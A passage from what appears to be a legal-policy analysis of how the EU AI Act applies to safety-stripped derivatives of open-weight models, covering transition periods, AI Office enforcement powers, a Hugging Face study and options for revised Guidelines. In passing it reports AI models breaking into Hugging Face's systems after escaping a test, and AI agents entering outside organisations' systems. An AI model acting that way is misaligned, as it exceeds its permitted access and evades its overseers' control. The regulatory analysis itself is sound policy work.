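Under recital 103, uploading a model to an open repository is not monetisation in itself. A company that sells hosted access might therefore keep the exemptions, as long as it also offers the same weights for free download under a suitable licence. The exception for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and a small turnover, could also protect a one-person business that sells safety-stripped models to other microenterprises, provided it meets the other conditions, including making the weights public.

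The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. Clifford Chance notes that the provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the market. The summary must appear on the provider's official website and alongside the model on every public distribution channel. A small publisher might have to use its repository page as both the website and the distribution channel.

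The exemptions do not cover systemic-risk models, so they cannot remove any safety duty. They matter mainly for ordinary fine-tunes that pass the threshold for a significant change.

### Derivatives of models from before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period until 2 August 2027. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who publishes a derivative of such a model today is also covered by this transition period.

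Shortly before the Guidelines appeared, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that every later derivative should share the original's transition period. The firm considered it absurd to regulate a minor tweak while the whole original was still free of duties. It also argued that a modifier cannot usefully document changes to a model that has no documentation yet. It feared that the burden would fall on many small companies and discourage them from adapting models, and that private claimants might sue modifiers at once, while the transition period still protected the original provider.

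Clifford Chance reads the Guidelines differently. In its view, an outsider who significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025 seems to fall under the rules immediately, but only for the modified model. The original provider, by contrast, keeps the transition period for its own later versions under the lifecycle rule. The firm adds that the Commission appears to avoid calling an outsider's derivative a "new model", and that the rule may not be straightforward to apply. In November 2025, practitioners writing for artificialintelligenceact.eu still found the position of such modifiers unclear.

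| What happens to a model first placed on the market in 2024 | Clifford Chance's reading | Simmons & Simmons' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Its provider releases an update in 2026 | Comply by August 2027 | Comply by August 2027 |
| An outsider placed a significantly changed version on the market in early 2025 | Comply by August 2027 | Comply by August 2027 |
| An outsider does so in 2026 | Comply immediately | Comply by August 2027 |

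Clifford Chance's reading fits the text better. Article 111(3) protects providers of models that were already on the market, and a significantly changed model from 2026 was not among them. The Guidelines also considerably weaken Simmons & Simmons' first argument, because under them a minor change does not normally make anyone a provider.

The missing documentation is still a difficulty, especially for systemic-risk models. Suppose a company strips the safeguards from Llama 3.1-405B and places the result on the market in December 2026, and the Commission treats the stripping as a significant change. The company would have to complete a full safety assessment immediately, but it could not count on using Meta's, because Meta would have until August 2027 to comply for the original model and might not have completed one yet. This mismatch lasts only until the transition period ends in August 2027.

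### Modified models that stay in-house

The European Commission considers a model placed on the market, even if it is never published, when a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The rules therefore probably cover an insurer that uses a safety-stripped model to decide on claims, but not a company that strips a model only to study how attackers might use it.

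Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this exclusion as ending once a model is deployed, even internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), by one of its researchers, examines four ways to bring internal deployment within the Act. Under one of them, as Apollo Research summarises it, a developer puts an AI system into service for its own use, and recital 97 arguably brings the general-purpose model inside it under the Act too. The difficulty is that Article 3(10) requires a model to be supplied, and a company that runs a model only for itself does not obviously supply it to anyone.

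The question became more pressing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The answer is much clearer for a private person who runs a stripped model at home. That person does not place it on the market, because nobody else receives the model and there is no commercial activity.

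## Can regulators act against anyone?

Many people who publish safety-stripped models may not be providers under the Act. This would limit enforcement, because the Commission can use its powers over general-purpose models only against providers.

### What the Commission can do to a provider

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four powers, which it exercises through the AI Office:

| Article | Power | Example for a stripped model that has a provider |
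|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask how the modifier removed the refusals and what tests it ran |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and request access to it | Test how much help the model gives with an attack |
| 93 | Request measures, from mitigating risks to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | Have the provider take down the weights and offer a filtered service instead |
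| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fine a company that published the model without assessing its systemic risk |

The percentage determines the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A start-up that sells stripped models and has a turnover of €2 million could in theory face a fine of €15 million, although Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

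The Commission normally starts by sending the provider questions. If the provider ignores them, the Commission can ask again and then fine it for not answering (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), even if there is no other breach (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). False, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines, as can refusing access to the model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could recall models "in extreme cases".

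### When a derivative has no provider

Suppose a hobbyist removes the safety training from Llama 3.1-405B and uploads the weights for free. The AI Office can download the file and test it without asking anyone for access, which it could not do with a closed model. But if the tests show that the model gives serious help with an attack, the office has nobody to order to take measures under Article 93 or to fine under Article 101. The hobbyist is probably not a provider, and Article 91 does not cover the repository that hosts the file.

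*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels the AI Office now has for reporting problems: one for the general public, one for companies that build on general-purpose models, and one for whistleblowers. Under Article 89, a complaint from a company that builds on a model must include a contact point for the model's provider. This is hard to supply if the only contact is a pseudonym and the person behind it may not be a provider.

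The Commission may also need information from a modifier, such as how much compute the change took, to decide whether that modifier is a provider. But it can compel only providers to answer. It could still send a request because the modifier appears to be a provider. A company with customers in Europe would probably answer rather than risk a fine, but someone using an anonymous account could ignore the request.

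### Using the powers against the original provider

If no one can be held responsible for the derivative, the Commission can turn to the company that released the original, but only about that company's own duties. For a systemic-risk model, it could ask whether the company tested a version without refusals before publishing the weights, and what the company concluded. The Commission could also remove the original's refusals itself as part of an evaluation under Article 92. It could fine the company for an inadequate assessment if the company had ignored an obvious risk, but not merely because someone else later modified the model.

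The Commission expects to send more requests for information and access to providers that have not signed the Code of Practice, because it knows less about how they comply. Those providers include most of the companies behind the largest open-weight models. But providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, so Meta does not yet have to show an assessment of Llama 3.1-405B.

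The Commission's powers are weaker if the original is not a systemic-risk model. It can check the provider's paperwork, but none of that covers whether the model refuses harmful requests. Article 93 does not expressly limit restrictions and recalls to systemic-risk models, but the Commission would struggle to justify recalling an ordinary model on the grounds that other people had removed safeguards the rules never required.

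### What a recall could achieve

The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems. Recalling a system means having it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The provider of a hosted model can do this by switching off access. A provider that has published a model's weights can stop offering the model and tell business customers to stop using it, but it cannot retrieve or disable other people's copies.

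Recalling the original could make the choice of available models worse, because the guarded version would disappear from its official page while the stripped copies stayed online under other names. Companies that follow the rules would lose a model they use for harmless work, but people looking for a model without refusals could still download the stripped copies.

The original provider might still get some stripped copies removed if its licence forbids removing safeguards, because it could ask repositories to take down copies that breach the licence. It has no such argument if it released the model under a permissive licence. The European Commission could ask the provider to try, but a fine for failing to retrieve files the provider does not control would be hard to defend. The Commission already accepts a similar limit for models released before August 2025. Providers do not have to retrain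 those models where retraining is impossible for actions performed in the past.

A recall is therefore most useful soon after release. If the AI Office found within days that a model was dangerous without its refusals, taking down the weights could prevent many downloads. After a few months, a recall would mainly affect later versions and the provider's next release.

### Designation and alerts from the scientific panel

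The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert* from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give reasons and identify a contact point for the provider. The Commission can then request information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to designate it.

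The Commission can designate a model as systemic-risk in two cases. If the model is below the compute threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact, the safety duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed, but must give new reasons. If the provider failed to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may also be fined.

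Nothing in Article 51 prevents the Commission from designating a derivative separately from its original. The Commission could sensibly do so if someone took a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trained it further to make it much better at hacking, because the derivative would have capabilities that the original lacked.

Designating a safety-stripped copy separately makes much less sense. If stripping is not a significant change, the copy is legally still the original model, so designating one means designating both. If it is a significant change, the Commission can treat the copy as a separate model, but the criteria in Annex XIII concern capabilities and reach, and the copy scores no higher on these than the original. The Commission could add a criterion about missing safeguards by amending the Annex through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or Council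 can block. Even then, designation would not make a hobbyist a provider.

Designating the original model would be more effective. Kimi K2.5, for example, is probably below the compute threshold, but the Commission could still designate it if it found its capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Moonshot would then have to assess the model's risks, including the risk of someone removing its safeguards. The weights would already be public, so the main benefit would come with Moonshot's later models.

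### Enforcement since August 2026

In its first formal requests, made on 24 August, the Commission asked some developers of advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions.

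Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the recipients. She said the Commission did not send requests to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. Mätzler, who represents model providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

The next requests concerned the summer's break-ins, in which AI agents entered outside organisations' systems. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission had followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices.

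None of these reported questions concerns a modified model. A company that publishes derivatives could be among the unnamed recipients of the copyright questions, but there is no sign that the Commission has asked anyone about removed safeguards. It has so far concentrated on large developers that are clearly providers. Even in their cases the law leaves room for dispute, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test.

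### Criticism of the AI Office's resources

The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The New York Times later put the AI safety unit at about 40 people and found that a lack of staff and money had hampered enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 people by 2030. AI Founders, which reports their letter in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), expects enforcement to be selective and to rely on complaints until the team grows.

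Members of the European Parliament have criticised the pace too. Axel Voss said that enforcement was not at the level he would like, and Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. In November, three civil society groups, researchers and two members of parliament signed an open letter asking for the capacity to verify what providers claim about their compute and test results. They also urged the Commission to go beyond information requests and, if necessary, use market removal and fines.

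The Commission has publicly replied by pointing to what it is doing. It presented a new enforcement team on 31 July, as *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) reports, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper". This is a better reply to the charge of inactivity than to the charge of understaffing, because a team of this size can question a few dozen companies but could not investigate thousands of derivatives one by one.

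### What model publishers do on Hugging Face

With so little supervision, much depends on what publishers do on their own. *Studying AI Act Mentions*, from the University of Passau, offers the best available evidence of this. The researchers collected all public models, datasets and applications created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026. They searched more than 4.2 million description pages, one million discussions and 73 million change records for references to the Act. Two people classified the matches independently and agreed on 96% of them. They discarded more than half, often because "AIA" is also the code for the Arosi language.

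Only 1,394 description pages mentioned the Act, about 0.03% of the total. Among model pages alone, 1,012 of about two million did. Nearly all of those, 955, claimed compliance or stated who was responsible, typically in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some publishers said responsibility lay with users or with the developers of the original model. These statements can inform users, but they do not change who the provider is under the Act.

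Nine pages on the whole site stated that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One publisher relied on 10^23 FLOP as a threshold in the Act, but that figure is only the Commission's rule of thumb.

Users rarely report each other. The researchers found 15 discussions that alleged a violation, and one person had started ten of them. Other users reported that person as spam in three cases, and repository owners hid two of the discussions. Of the remaining five, four concerned licences and copyright, and one a model's ethics. The AI Office therefore cannot expect the site's users to do much of its monitoring.

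The low numbers do not prove that publishers are breaking the law. Many models on the site are not general-purpose, many modifiers are not providers, and a publisher can comply without mentioning the Act. The search also covered only English text and did not separate derivatives from originals. The researchers suspect that many publishers rely on the open-source exemptions. These publishers may often be mistaken, because a model without a licence cannot qualify, and earlier research cited in the paper found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence.

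They recommend that Hugging Face automatically check whether a model needs documentation and prompt its publisher to add it. This could reach far more people than the AI Office can. It would help careful publishers most, because someone who removes models' safeguards under a pseudonym can dismiss the prompt.

### Four choices for revised Guidelines

The Commission has not set a date for revising the Guidelines, but it plans to draw on experience from its own enforcement and on court rulings. It will gain little experience with derivatives if it never opens a case about one. It has four main choices for stripped models:

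| Choice | Who would be caught | Who would escape | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the compute criterion | Companies that retrain a model on a very large scale | Almost everyone who strips a model | Low for modifiers, but the Commission cannot easily verify the figures |
| Add a trigger for removed safeguards | Commercial publishers of stripped systemic-risk models | Hobbyists and those who strip smaller models | Low for testing, high for tracing uploaders |
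| Presume that the original provider is responsible | Developers of open-weight systemic-risk models | Modifiers and developers of smaller models | High for each model, but few models to check |
| Leave stripped models to other law | Companies that offer harmful products and hosts that ignore valid reports | Most people who publish only the weights of text models | Low for the AI Office, higher for national authorities and courts |

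**Keeping the compute criterion** would suit ordinary fine-tuners. However, a model's weights do not record how much compute someone used to change them, so the Commission would have to rely on the modifier's own figure or estimate it from other evidence. By contrast, anyone can detect a loss of refusals by testing the model.

A trigger for removed safeguards could apply when someone deliberately removes or disables a systemic-risk model's safety training. This would fit the existing test of a significant change in systemic risk if the Commission accepts that this risk includes the likelihood of misuse. The trigger would not cover companies that weaken refusals by accident or people who publish only a script for removing safeguards. Without the word "deliberately", it would also cover accidental cases, and everyone who fine-tunes a systemic-risk model would have to test its refusals before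 publishing.

Testing would take little compute. 10a Labs' latest count is about 338 new safety-stripped models published a month. If all of them had 70 billion parameters, sending each one 288 harmful requests would take about 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP in total. One H100 chip could do that in about two hours at the efficiency of training, or in less than a day if generating answers were a tenth as efficient.

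Following up the results would take far longer. If an official spent one day on each model to trace the uploader and write to them, 338 models would take nearly half the monthly working time of a 36-person unit. Limiting the trigger to systemic-risk models would reduce the work considerably, because most stripped models are small.

The third choice would put the burden on companies that the Commission can find and fine. But guidelines can only interpret the Act, and the Commission can fine providers only for their own breaches under Article 101, so it could not presume that Meta or Mistral is liable for models that other people have modified. It could state that a developer of an open-weight systemic-risk model must assess a version without refusals before release, though a modifier who later removed the refusals would still have no obligations. The AI Office would then have to check only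 a handful of assessments a year, but each could involve expensive tests of dangerous capabilities.

If the Commission left stripped models to other law, the AI Office would keep its staff for the largest developers. Some of the work would pass to national authorities, many of which are not ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. In the other countries, it may be unclear whom to contact about a harmful product built on a stripped model.

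The Commission could combine a rule triggered by removing safeguards with a duty for original providers to test for stripping, since the two apply to different people at different times. Together they would cover most companies in the chain from the first release to a commercial stripped copy. Hobbyists who upload stripped models for free would remain outside the rules, because the Act itself requires commercial activity, and only the Parliament and the Council could change that. Uuk reports that some members of parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act to close gaps. Even then, a victim could not sue an uploader nobody can identify.
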